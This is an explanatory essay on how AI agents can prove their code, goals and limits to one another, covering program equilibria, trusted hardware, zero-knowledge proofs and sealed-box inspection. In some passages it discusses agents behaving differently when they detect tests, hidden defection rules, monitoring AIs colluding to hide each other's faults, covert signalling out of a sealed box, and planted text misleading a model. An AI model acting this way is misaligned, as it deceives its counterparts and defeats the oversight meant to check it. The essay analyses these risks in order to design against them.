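Every program also needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. In Duclaux and colleagues' examples, a program works out, for each candidate in its belief, what it would do if it knew it faced that candidate. It then adds up the probabilities of the candidates with which it would cooperate, and it cooperates if the total is at least α, a threshold they call the *caution parameter*.

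For example, suppose the belief puts probability 0.7 on DUPOC, which cooperates only after proving that its opponent will, and 0.3 on a program that always defects. DUPOC would cooperate with a copy of itself and defect against the other program, so a version with α = 0.6 cooperates and one with α = 0.8 defects.

Under this rule, DUPOC is no longer guaranteed to avoid exploitation. If the map gives the same 0.7 and 0.3 belief when the opponent is the unconditional defector, the version with α = 0.6 cooperates and gets −1, because it has a correct proof that the likely candidate cooperates but is actually playing the defector.

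### Why undetectable changes rule out cooperation

A transparency map can reveal a lot about a program and still be useless for cooperation. If a player can switch to a program that acts differently but leaves the opponent with the same belief, the opponent's program cannot respond to the change, so the player can defect without consequences.

Duclaux and colleagues make this precise. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program it might submit, every belief its program might receive and every action in the base game, there is a substitute program that

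1. leads the opponent's program to receive the same belief as the original program, and
2. takes the chosen action when it receives the given belief.

They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which neither player chooses its program at random have exactly the same outcomes as the base game's pure-strategy equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

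To see why, suppose that programs *p₁* and *p₂* form an equilibrium and take actions *a₁* and *a₂*, and that player 1 would do better against *a₂* with some other action *x*.

1. Player 1 can find a substitute for *p₁* that takes action *x* on the belief *p₁* received and that player 2's program cannot distinguish from *p₁*.
2. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still takes *a₂*.
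3. Player 2 has not changed its program, so the substitute receives the same belief as *p₁* did and takes *x*.
4. Player 1 is now better off, which contradicts the assumption that *p₁* and *p₂* form an equilibrium. So *a₁* must already be player 1's best reply to *a₂*.

The same argument applies to player 2, so *a₁* and *a₂* are an equilibrium of the base game. Conversely, suppose two actions are an equilibrium of the base game, and each player submits a program that always takes that player's action. Neither program reacts to anything, so a player who deviates can only change its own action, which does not raise its payoff. The two programs are therefore also an equilibrium.

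In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player who can deviate undetected is enough to prevent cooperation in these equilibria. Steps 1 to 4 show that this player must defect. If the other player's program cooperated, it would get −1, so its designer would do better to submit a program that always defects. Disclosure by one side is therefore not enough for cooperation if the other side can change its behaviour undetected.

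### What black-box testing can detect

*Black-box testing* means giving a program sample inputs and recording what it does, without reading its code. Duclaux and colleagues use it to illustrate undetectable deviations. If the other side sees only how the program behaves on a fixed set of test inputs, a designer can make it do anything on every other input.

Suppose a company tests a trading agent on 1,000 deals, all worth less than $10,000. The agent's designer could have added a rule that makes it break any agreement worth more than that. The agent would pass every test, and a million more tests below $10,000 would not expose the rule.

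The result changes if the agent cannot tell tests from real interactions. Suppose it defects on a fraction *f* of all inputs, chosen at random, and its partner cooperates only if the agent passes one test drawn from the same inputs. The agent passes with probability 1 − *f* and then has an expected payoff of 2 + *f* with the standard payoffs. If it fails, it gets at most 0. Its average payoff is therefore at most (1 − *f*)(2 + *f*) = 2 − *f* − *f*², which is less than the 2 it would get by always cooperating.

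One test that the agent cannot recognise can thus deter defection that any number of recognisable tests would miss. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to evaluation awareness, the concern that AI systems may behave differently when they detect a test. Anyone offering test results as evidence of cooperation should therefore explain why the agent could not have told the tests from the real interaction.

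### How much transparency cooperation needed

The theorem covers the extreme case in which a player can hide any change in its behaviour. To study the cases between that and full transparency, Duclaux and colleagues ran a computer experiment with the eight programs from their earlier Prisoner's Dilemma analysis. They adapted each program to take a belief as input and gave all eight the same caution parameter.

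The beliefs came from two families of transparency maps. Both spread probability over programs similar to the one submitted, but they measure similarity differently:

- *Behavioural* maps count how many of the eight possible opponents two programs treat differently.
- *Syntactic* maps count how many edits it takes to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the code.

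A candidate's probability is proportional to *e*^(−*d*/*T*), where *d* is its distance from the actual program. The temperature *T* controls how widely the belief spreads. For example, DUPOC and the tit-for-tat program act differently against two of the eight opponents, so their behavioural distance is 2. At *T* = 1, a program facing DUPOC assigns 67 percent probability to DUPOC, 9 percent to tit for tat and the rest to the other six. The candidates with which DUPOC would cooperate have a total probability of 77 percent, so another copy of DUPOC cooperates if α is 0.7 but not if it is 0.8.

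The same temperature can be more informative in one family than in the other, so the researchers used a common scale. They assumed that the opponent was equally likely to be any of the eight programs and that the other side saw one candidate drawn at random from the belief. The transparency level *t* is the average share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this draw removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Eight equally likely programs represent 3 bits of uncertainty, so a draw at *t* = 0.5 leaves 1.5 bits on average, about as much as a choice among three equally likely programs.

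The researchers found all the equilibria at 101 levels of transparency, spaced 0.01 apart. They also repeated their simulation of evolution, which uses *replicator dynamics*. The table shows the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural maps | Syntactic maps |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
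| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

The change was abrupt. With behavioural maps and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at *t* = 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation was also an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. The same happened at the other caution levels and with syntactic maps. At every higher level of transparency, full cooperation and mutual defection both remained equilibria, and populations always reached full cooperation.

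Below the threshold, populations almost always ended in mutual defection. With behavioural maps, populations in three narrow ranges of low transparency instead cycled among several programs, and both players cooperated about 20 percent of the time. Programs with a caution of 1 cooperate only if they are certain, so they needed full transparency in both families.

Less cautious programs therefore needed less information but ran a greater risk of cooperating with a defector. At low caution, syntactic maps supported cooperation at lower levels of transparency than behavioural maps did, but at a caution of 0.8 or 0.9, syntactic maps required more transparency. Cooperation therefore depends both on how much information a signal contains and on whether it separates the programs that should be treated differently.

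This kind of cooperation can harm third parties, for instance when AI systems meant to check each other's work agree not to report each other's faults.

### How far the experiment generalises

The experiment comes from a preprint and covers only eight programs. Its main results also depend on the earlier assumption that the proofs DUPOC needs in two unresolved pairings are too long to find.

Under the opposite assumption, there is no longer a single threshold. Full cooperation is still possible at high transparency. At the higher caution levels, it is also possible in some ranges of low transparency but disappears in gaps above them, so more transparency could destroy cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues have no general theorem that greater transparency increases cooperation. They point out that greater transparency makes deviations easier to detect but also changes the beliefs that programs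 receive, which may change how the original programs act.

The transparency scale also understates how much the programs could infer about each other. It measures how much one random draw from the belief reveals, but each program receives the entire distribution. All eight programs differ in both behaviour and code, so each produces a different belief at any level above zero. A program with access to the transparency map could identify its opponent from the belief. The adapted programs don't do this. They only add up probabilities and compare the total with α. The thresholds in the table therefore apply to programs that use this rule, and more sophisticated programs might cooperate, or exploit others, at much lower levels.

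### Why slight noise can remove the value of commitment

An older economics result seems to contradict this. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied games in which a leader acts first and a follower sees the action before replying. Leaders often benefit from moving first, but Bagwell found that this advantage disappears if the follower's observation is even slightly unreliable.

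The earlier game with Left and Right shows why. Suppose Column moves first and Row sees the move. If Row sees it perfectly, Column plays Right, Row replies with Up, and Column gets 2 instead of 1. Suppose instead that Row sees the wrong move 1 percent of the time. If Row is sure that Column plays Right, it will dismiss any sign of Left as an error and play Up. But then Column can switch to Left without changing Row's reply, and get 3. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is therefore the original one, in which Column gets 1.

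This argument depends on Column's choice being completely predictable. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* replied that Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium with random choices, which comes close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. In the example here, Column plays Right about 99.5 percent of the time. Because Column sometimes plays Left, Row takes a sign of Left seriously and responds with Down about half the time. This is just enough to deter Column from playing Left more often, and Column gets about 1.99.

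Laboratory evidence also favours a more optimistic view. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a different signal quality. The behaviour of experienced players did not support Bagwell's prediction.

A small cost of observing the leader's action can eliminate the value of commitment, as noise can. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, showed that in many standard games, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the action were hidden when the follower must pay even a little to see it. A follower who is certain what the leader will do has no reason to pay. But Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that contests where the follower can buy a more accurate signal have an equilibrium with random choices that fully preserves the value of commitment.

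Alice and Bobble avoid the problem because the AI's occasional defections make it worthwhile for Alice to keep paying for simulations. The arrangement can also survive some simulation errors. If the simulation were right only 95 percent of the time, there would still be an equilibrium in which the AI defects about 8.6 percent of the time and Alice simulates it about 88 percent of the time. Alice would expect about $14,300 instead of $16,250, and Bobble about $23,900 instead of $25,000.

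The similarity model avoids Bagwell's conclusion for another reason. His follower chooses a reply after seeing the signal and so can ignore it, whereas a threshold program has to act on the reading it receives. Suppose both players submit a threshold of 0.4 and one program receives a reported difference of 0.7. That program defects, even though its designer expected an exact copy and would conclude that the reading was an error. Because this response is automatic, a player who lowers its threshold loses some of the other's cooperation.

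The programs in Duclaux and colleagues' experiment are bound in the same way. They act on the belief the transparency map gives them, without adjusting it for what their designers expect the opponent to submit. If a designer could override the program after seeing the signal, the designer would always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperation would fail even if the signal were perfect. An arrangement that relies on a similarity score or a belief therefore needs a reliable way to stop designers from intervening after the signal arrives.

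## Proving that a disclosure is true

Both models assume that a disclosed type is true and that the program others read is the one that runs. In practice, agents need evidence for both assumptions.

Suppose a company sends a purchasing agent to negotiate with a seller. To win the seller's trust, it might make four different claims about the agent:

1. *This code exists.* The company can publish the file, or a *commitment* to it, which is a short fingerprint that it cannot later match to a different file. But it may never run the file.
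2. *This code is what will run.* The seller needs evidence that links the file to the machine that makes the offers.
3. *This code has a stated property*, such as never offering more than a certain price. This takes a mathematical proof or a careful inspection.
4. *This is the agent's utility function.* The seller needs to know what the agent is trying to achieve, including in situations that nobody has tested.

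### Why the utility function is the hardest to prove

A simple trading program might read a table of payoffs and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Its utility function is then another property of the code, so its owner can disclose the table and prove that the program uses it.

The owner of a trained neural network cannot disclose its goals separately, because whatever goals it has are spread across the same weights as everything else it has learned. Its behaviour may not reveal them either. Suppose a buying agent refuses every price above 60 in a hundred negotiations. It may value the object at 60, or it may value it at 90 and have learned that refusing brings the price down. In the second case it would accept a truly final offer of 75, but tests reveal this only if they include such an offer and the agent cannot tell that it is being tested.

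Proofs about training do not close this gap. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a method for proving that a committed model reaches a claimed score on its training objective. The method took about 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a test of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). The score shows how well the model does what its developers rewarded, but models with different goals could earn the same score.

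The agent's goals may also differ from its owner's. The most a company would pay depends on its plans and other options, which may not appear in any file, so a seller who understood the company's agent perfectly could still misjudge that limit.

### Trusted hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a computer in which a program's memory stays encrypted, so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how someone elsewhere can check what is running there, a procedure called *remote attestation*:

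1. The processor loads the software into protected memory and computes a fingerprint of it.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. If the program uses a graphics processor (GPU), that chip supplies its own signed report.
4. The other party checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it has read.

This is the most direct evidence that a particular program is running. However, the fingerprint covers only the software loaded at launch, so a program that later downloads new instructions can change its behaviour without changing its fingerprint. The program must also control the action. If the company's staff can send offers themselves, the seller gains little from knowing that an honest program is running. One solution is to give the protected program the only key that can sign a valid offer.

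Attestation can add little computing overhead. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, found that protection slowed language models on Nvidia's B200 chips by only 1 to 3 percent when well configured, but by 30 to 40 percent with standard software. On the older H100, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports losses of 4 to 8 percent, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports that, at a fixed rate of requests, output fell by 15 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 17 percent for one with 30 billion.

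None of these studies shows that the protection holds. Users must trust the manufacturer's design and keys, and anyone who can physically reach the machine. In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a device inserted between a computer's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the way current server processors encrypt memory, and concludes that a fix requires new hardware. According to SC Media, TEE.fail can obtain the keys that sign attestations, and neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from an older AMD server processor.

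Physical attacks are a particular problem for disclosure because the agent's owner has the strongest motive to fake an attestation and may also own the machine. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack. The other side should therefore insist on a machine that the agent's owner cannot physically access, though it must then trust whoever runs the data centre.

### Proving what a model computed

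A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. A company can commit to its model's weights, run the model, and prove that the committed weights produce this output from this input. The seller doesn't need to see the weights or trust the hardware. But the proof arrives only after the output, so the two sides should agree that an offer without a valid proof doesn't count.

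Most of a neural network's computation is adding up long lists of products. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the *sumcheck* protocol, which lets a verifier check a long sum without computing it. For example, let *f*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy*. The prover claims that the four values of *f* where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1 add up to 11.

1. The prover adds up the values over *y* only, which leaves a formula in *x*, and sends it: 5*x* + 3. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11.
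2. The verifier picks a random *x*, say 4, where the formula gives 23.
3. The prover sends *f*(4, *y*) = 7*y* + 8. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 8 and 15, add up to 23.
4. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 10, and computes *f*(4, 10) itself. The answer is 78, which matches 7 × 10 + 8.

A prover who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks *x* from billions of numbers, the false formula will almost certainly give the wrong value there. The prover must then defend that wrong value in the next round, and so on until the verifier computes the last value itself. Each round deals with one variable, so 30 rounds can check a sum of about a billion terms. Zero-knowledge systems add random masks so that these messages don't reveal the data.

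Proving has become much faster. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports a proving time of 599 seconds for GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter model, down from 3,601 seconds with an earlier system. *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model with zkLLM (2024), and notes that a 2,000-token reply would take about 18 days if every token needed its own pass. Newer systems avoid this by proving a whole reply at once. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. He also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that has handled a model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are active for each token.

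| System | Model | What it proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ZKTorch** | Llama 2, 7 billion | One token | 2,646 seconds |
| **zkLLM** | Llama 2, 7 billion | One pass | 388 seconds |
| **zkLLM** | Llama 2, 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| **Sable** | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| **FlashProve** | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | Batches of 1,024-token windows | About 111 tokens per second |

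The 388-second figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Xia and colleagues warn that such results are not directly comparable, because the hardware, security levels and input lengths differ. Proving also remains much slower than running the model. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

Solberg's proof is not zero-knowledge, and he estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. FlashProve hides the weights, but by Solberg's account it accepts a reply that someone has cut short. In a negotiation, a company could then shorten "I accept if you deliver by Friday" to "I accept".

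Both systems also replace the usual model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's tests on one standard text, this version's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3 percent of the time. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that such a proof doesn't cover the model that companies run. This is a serious problem for a commercial chatbot, but two negotiators could agree that the whole-number version will make the decisions.

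Song instead proposes to check random samples of the original model's computation. With his default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. These checks may be good enough to catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, but not for a negotiation, where changing a single token can turn a refusal into an acceptance.

### Computing with values that nobody reveals

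*Secure multi-party computation* lets several parties calculate a result from their private data without showing it to one another. Suppose a buyer with value 90 and a seller with value 10 want to know the midpoint of their values. They do the arithmetic modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits.

1. The buyer splits 90 into two random-looking numbers, 517 and 573, which add up to 1,090, or 90 modulo 1,000. It keeps 517 and sends 573 to the seller.
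2. The seller splits 10 into 304 and 706, keeps 706 and sends 304 to the buyer.
3. The buyer adds 517 and 304 to get 821. The seller adds 573 and 706 to get 279 modulo 1,000.
4. They exchange these totals, which add up to 100 modulo 1,000. The midpoint is 50.

Neither trader could learn anything from the single number it received in the first two steps. But the buyer knows its own value, so it can work out from the final total that the seller's value is 10. Secure computation does not hide what a party can infer from the result, so a designer should check what each party could infer.

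Secure multiparty computation doesn't guarantee that the inputs are true. The seller could enter 80 instead of 10, the kind of lie that prevents efficient trade in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. Each party needs separate evidence that the other's input is genuine. With more than two parties, each must also trust the others not to pool their numbers to reconstruct its secret.

DiGiovanni and Clifton point to a 2021 system by Knott and colleagues that applies secure computation to machine learning, but do not estimate its overhead. Multiplication usually requires the parties to exchange further messages, and a large language model performs billions of multiplications per token. Secure computation is therefore much better suited to comparing two prices than to running a large agent.

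### Contracts that carry themselves out

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain, a shared record maintained by many computers. Anyone can read the contract, and the computers run it as written, so it is good evidence of which code will run. Its users must still trust that the code has no mistakes, that no group controls the blockchain, and that any outside information the contract uses is correct. They also pay a fee that grows with the amount of computation, because many computers repeat the work. Running a large neural network this way is impractical, but a contract could check a short proof of what the neural network did.

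A contract can also hold deposits, which may make it unnecessary for agents to read each other's programs or know each other's goals. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other player does. If each player deposits 1.5 and loses it by defecting, cooperation becomes the dominant strategy. The contract still needs a reliable way to detect defection, which is easy if defecting means failing to make a payment on the same blockchain, but hard if it means delivering poor work.

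Ordinary smart contracts are public, so they are poorly suited to handling secret information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest using private smart contracts, which Kosba and colleagues described in 2016.

### Inspection by an auditor

An auditor can examine the code, weights and training records, test the agent, and report on it without publishing any of this material. Unlike the other methods, an audit can address vague but important questions, such as whether the agent tends to deceive. But the result is an opinion, so the other side must trust the auditor's competence and independence. An audit mostly requires expert time, and a new version of the agent may need a new audit.

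An audit is more useful when combined with attestation. The auditor can sign a fingerprint of the exact files it examined, and the hardware can then show that those files are running. Without this link, the company could pass the audit with one agent and negotiate with another.

### Bargaining inside trusted hardware

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, combine several of these methods to help an inventor sell an idea. An investor won't pay for an idea it has not seen, but once it has seen the idea, it can use it without paying. In their arrangement, AI agents negotiate inside trusted hardware:

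1. The inventor gives its agent the idea, and the investor gives its agent a maximum budget.
2. The agents discuss the idea freely inside the protected environment.
3. If both accept a price, the investor receives the idea and the inventor receives the payment.
4. If either withdraws, the environment deletes everything.

Suppose an idea is worth $8 million with the investor's help and $4 million without it. If the agents split the gain equally, the investor pays the inventor $6 million and keeps $2 million. Without the arrangement, the inventor would stay silent and get $4 million, and the investor would get nothing.

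Stephenson and colleagues also estimate how valuable a secret the hardware can protect. They divide it among several providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. Let *p* be the chance of detecting any one provider's breach, and *C* the penalty. If detections are independent, nobody notices the theft with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. Stealing a secret of value ω then doesn't pay as long as

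ω ≤ *kC*(1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*)/(1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

At *p* = 0.5, the limit is *C* for one provider and 21*C* for three. But an earlier line in the same derivation uses *pᵏ* as the chance of detection, which would mean that the thieves are caught only if every breach is detected. The limit for three providers would then be 0.43*C*. Even the 21*C* limit assumes independence between providers, and one flaw in a widely used chip could expose several of them at once.

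The agents must also respond sensibly to the evidence. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten language models play an inventor's agent. One of the ten, Claude Opus 4.6, also scored how much each model disclosed on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| **It is not in a protected environment** | 0.303 |
| **It is in one, according to its instructions** | 0.445 |
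| **The same, and an attestation check passed** | 0.468 |
| **The same, but the check failed** | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less when the check failed, but their responses varied when it passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.531. On average, an unsupported claim raised disclosure far more than a successful check added to it. The attestations were simulated, and an agent might have reasons for caution other than doubts about security. Still, a designer would be wise to have ordinary code verify the signature before the model receives any secrets.

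### Exposing the strategy but not the data

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose building the agent from separate modules and exposing only the one that contains the strategy, so that sharing code doesn't reveal private information. A buyer's agent could disclose the rule "accept any price up to *v*" and keep the number *v* in a hidden file.

This works if the strategy is short enough to check for every possible value of *v*. The reader can then be sure that no hidden number will trigger unexpected behaviour. If the hidden module can contain code, or the strategy module is a neural network, that module could contain a secret instruction to defect.

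The strategy may also leak the data. If it always opens by offering half of *v*, an opening offer of 45 reveals that *v* is 90. A designer may also have tuned the visible rule to the private value, for example by hard-coding an opening offer based on it. Strategy and data are hardest to separate in a trained network, where the same weights hold both the strategy and what the network learned from its owner's data. Even if the data is in a separate file, that file may contain a false value, so the other side still needs evidence about the data.

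### Letting copies inspect each other in a sealed box

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's other proposal, each agent places a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and work out what the agents' commitments imply. The copies report only the resulting actions and permitted disclosures to the originals. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. The agents make all the decisions, so they need no mediator.

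The hardest part is recognising a forbidden message. In the war example, country 1's copy would learn which of two places is country 2's weak point. It could then report an agreed share of 0.7000 for the first place and 0.7001 for the second. Permitting only a short list of outputs can prevent this, but the copy could also use the deletion rule to send the message. If it broke the rules on purpose only when the weak point was in the first place, country 1 would learn the location from whether the box deleted its contents. The copy could even signal the location by when it reports. The box should therefore report at a fixed time, and the agents should agree on a penalty for the side that causes a deletion.

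A buyer could also learn the seller's limit through repeated use, by sending in one copy after another, each willing to pay slightly more, until one reaches an agreement. The agents should therefore cap the number of attempts.

The originals must also do what their copies reported. An agent could put a cooperative copy in the box and run a different program outside it, so the other side needs attestation or an enforceable contract as well. If the box runs on trusted hardware, it has the weaknesses of that hardware. A copy that is a language model might also be misled by text planted in the other agent's code.

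### Proving that a reservation price is below a bound

A buyer's *reservation price* is the most it would pay. Suppose a buyer's reservation price is 37, and it wants to prove that the number is below 50 without revealing it. It can use a *range proof*, a simple kind of zero-knowledge proof. Here is one version for whole numbers:

1. The buyer commits to 37. The commitment includes a random number, so the seller cannot find the price by trying every possibility.
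2. The buyer subtracts the price from 49, the highest number allowed, to get 12. In binary, with six digits, this is 001100.
3. It commits to each digit *b* and proves that *b*(*b* − 1) = 0, which is true only if *b* is 0 or 1.
4. It proves that the digits, multiplied by 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, add up to 49 minus the committed price.
5. It does the same for the price itself, 100101, to show that the price is not negative.

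If the price were 60, the difference would be −11, which no six binary digits can represent, so the proof would fail. The seller learns only that the committed number is between 0 and 49. A proof about these twelve digits requires far less computation than a proof about a language model with billions of weights.

Suppose a seller has no costs and names a price to a buyer whose reservation price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Without disclosure, the seller's best price is 50, which sells half the time and earns 25 on average. Now suppose that buyers with reservation prices below 50 can prove it. In a partial revelation game, this gives each of them a new set to disclose, the prices below 50. If they all disclose it, the seller's best price for them is 25, and its best price for everyone else is still 50.

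| | Without the proof | With the proof |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a sale** | 50% | 75% |
| **Seller's average income** | 25 | 31.25 |
| **Gain of a buyer at 37** | 0 | 12 |
| **Gain of a buyer at 90** | 40 | 40 |

No buyer is worse off. But if buyers could prove any bound they liked, unraveling could make each of them pay almost its full reservation price. Buyers may therefore be better off if everyone agrees to use a single bound.

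All of this assumes that the committed number is the buyer's real reservation price, but the range proof does not establish that. A buyer willing to pay 90 could commit to 37 and still complete every step. An auditor could examine the buyer's finances and plans before signing the commitment, but a reservation price also depends on preferences and alternatives that leave no record.

Stephenson and colleagues raise a more general problem, which is that proving selected properties can leave other important ones unknown. A customer who asks only for proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds may expect a forklift and receive an elephant. Similarly, a seller with proof of a buyer's price limit still doesn't know whether the buyer will pay on time.

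The agent may also ignore the committed price. A language model told to pay at most 37 could still agree to 55. To prevent this, the designer can pass every offer through a short program that reads the committed price and blocks anything higher. Attestation can show that this program is running and that only it can sign offers.

The seller then knows what the agent *can* pay, which may differ from what its owner *would* pay. Stephenson and colleagues note that a buyer can use a strict budget to commit itself to a low price. If a limit below 50 brings the price down to 25, a buyer who values the object at 90 will also want to set one, so the limit no longer reveals the buyer's type. The seller may refuse to lower its price, hoping the owner will send another agent with more money. To make the limit convincing, the owner would have to show that none of its other agents or accounts can buy the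 object.
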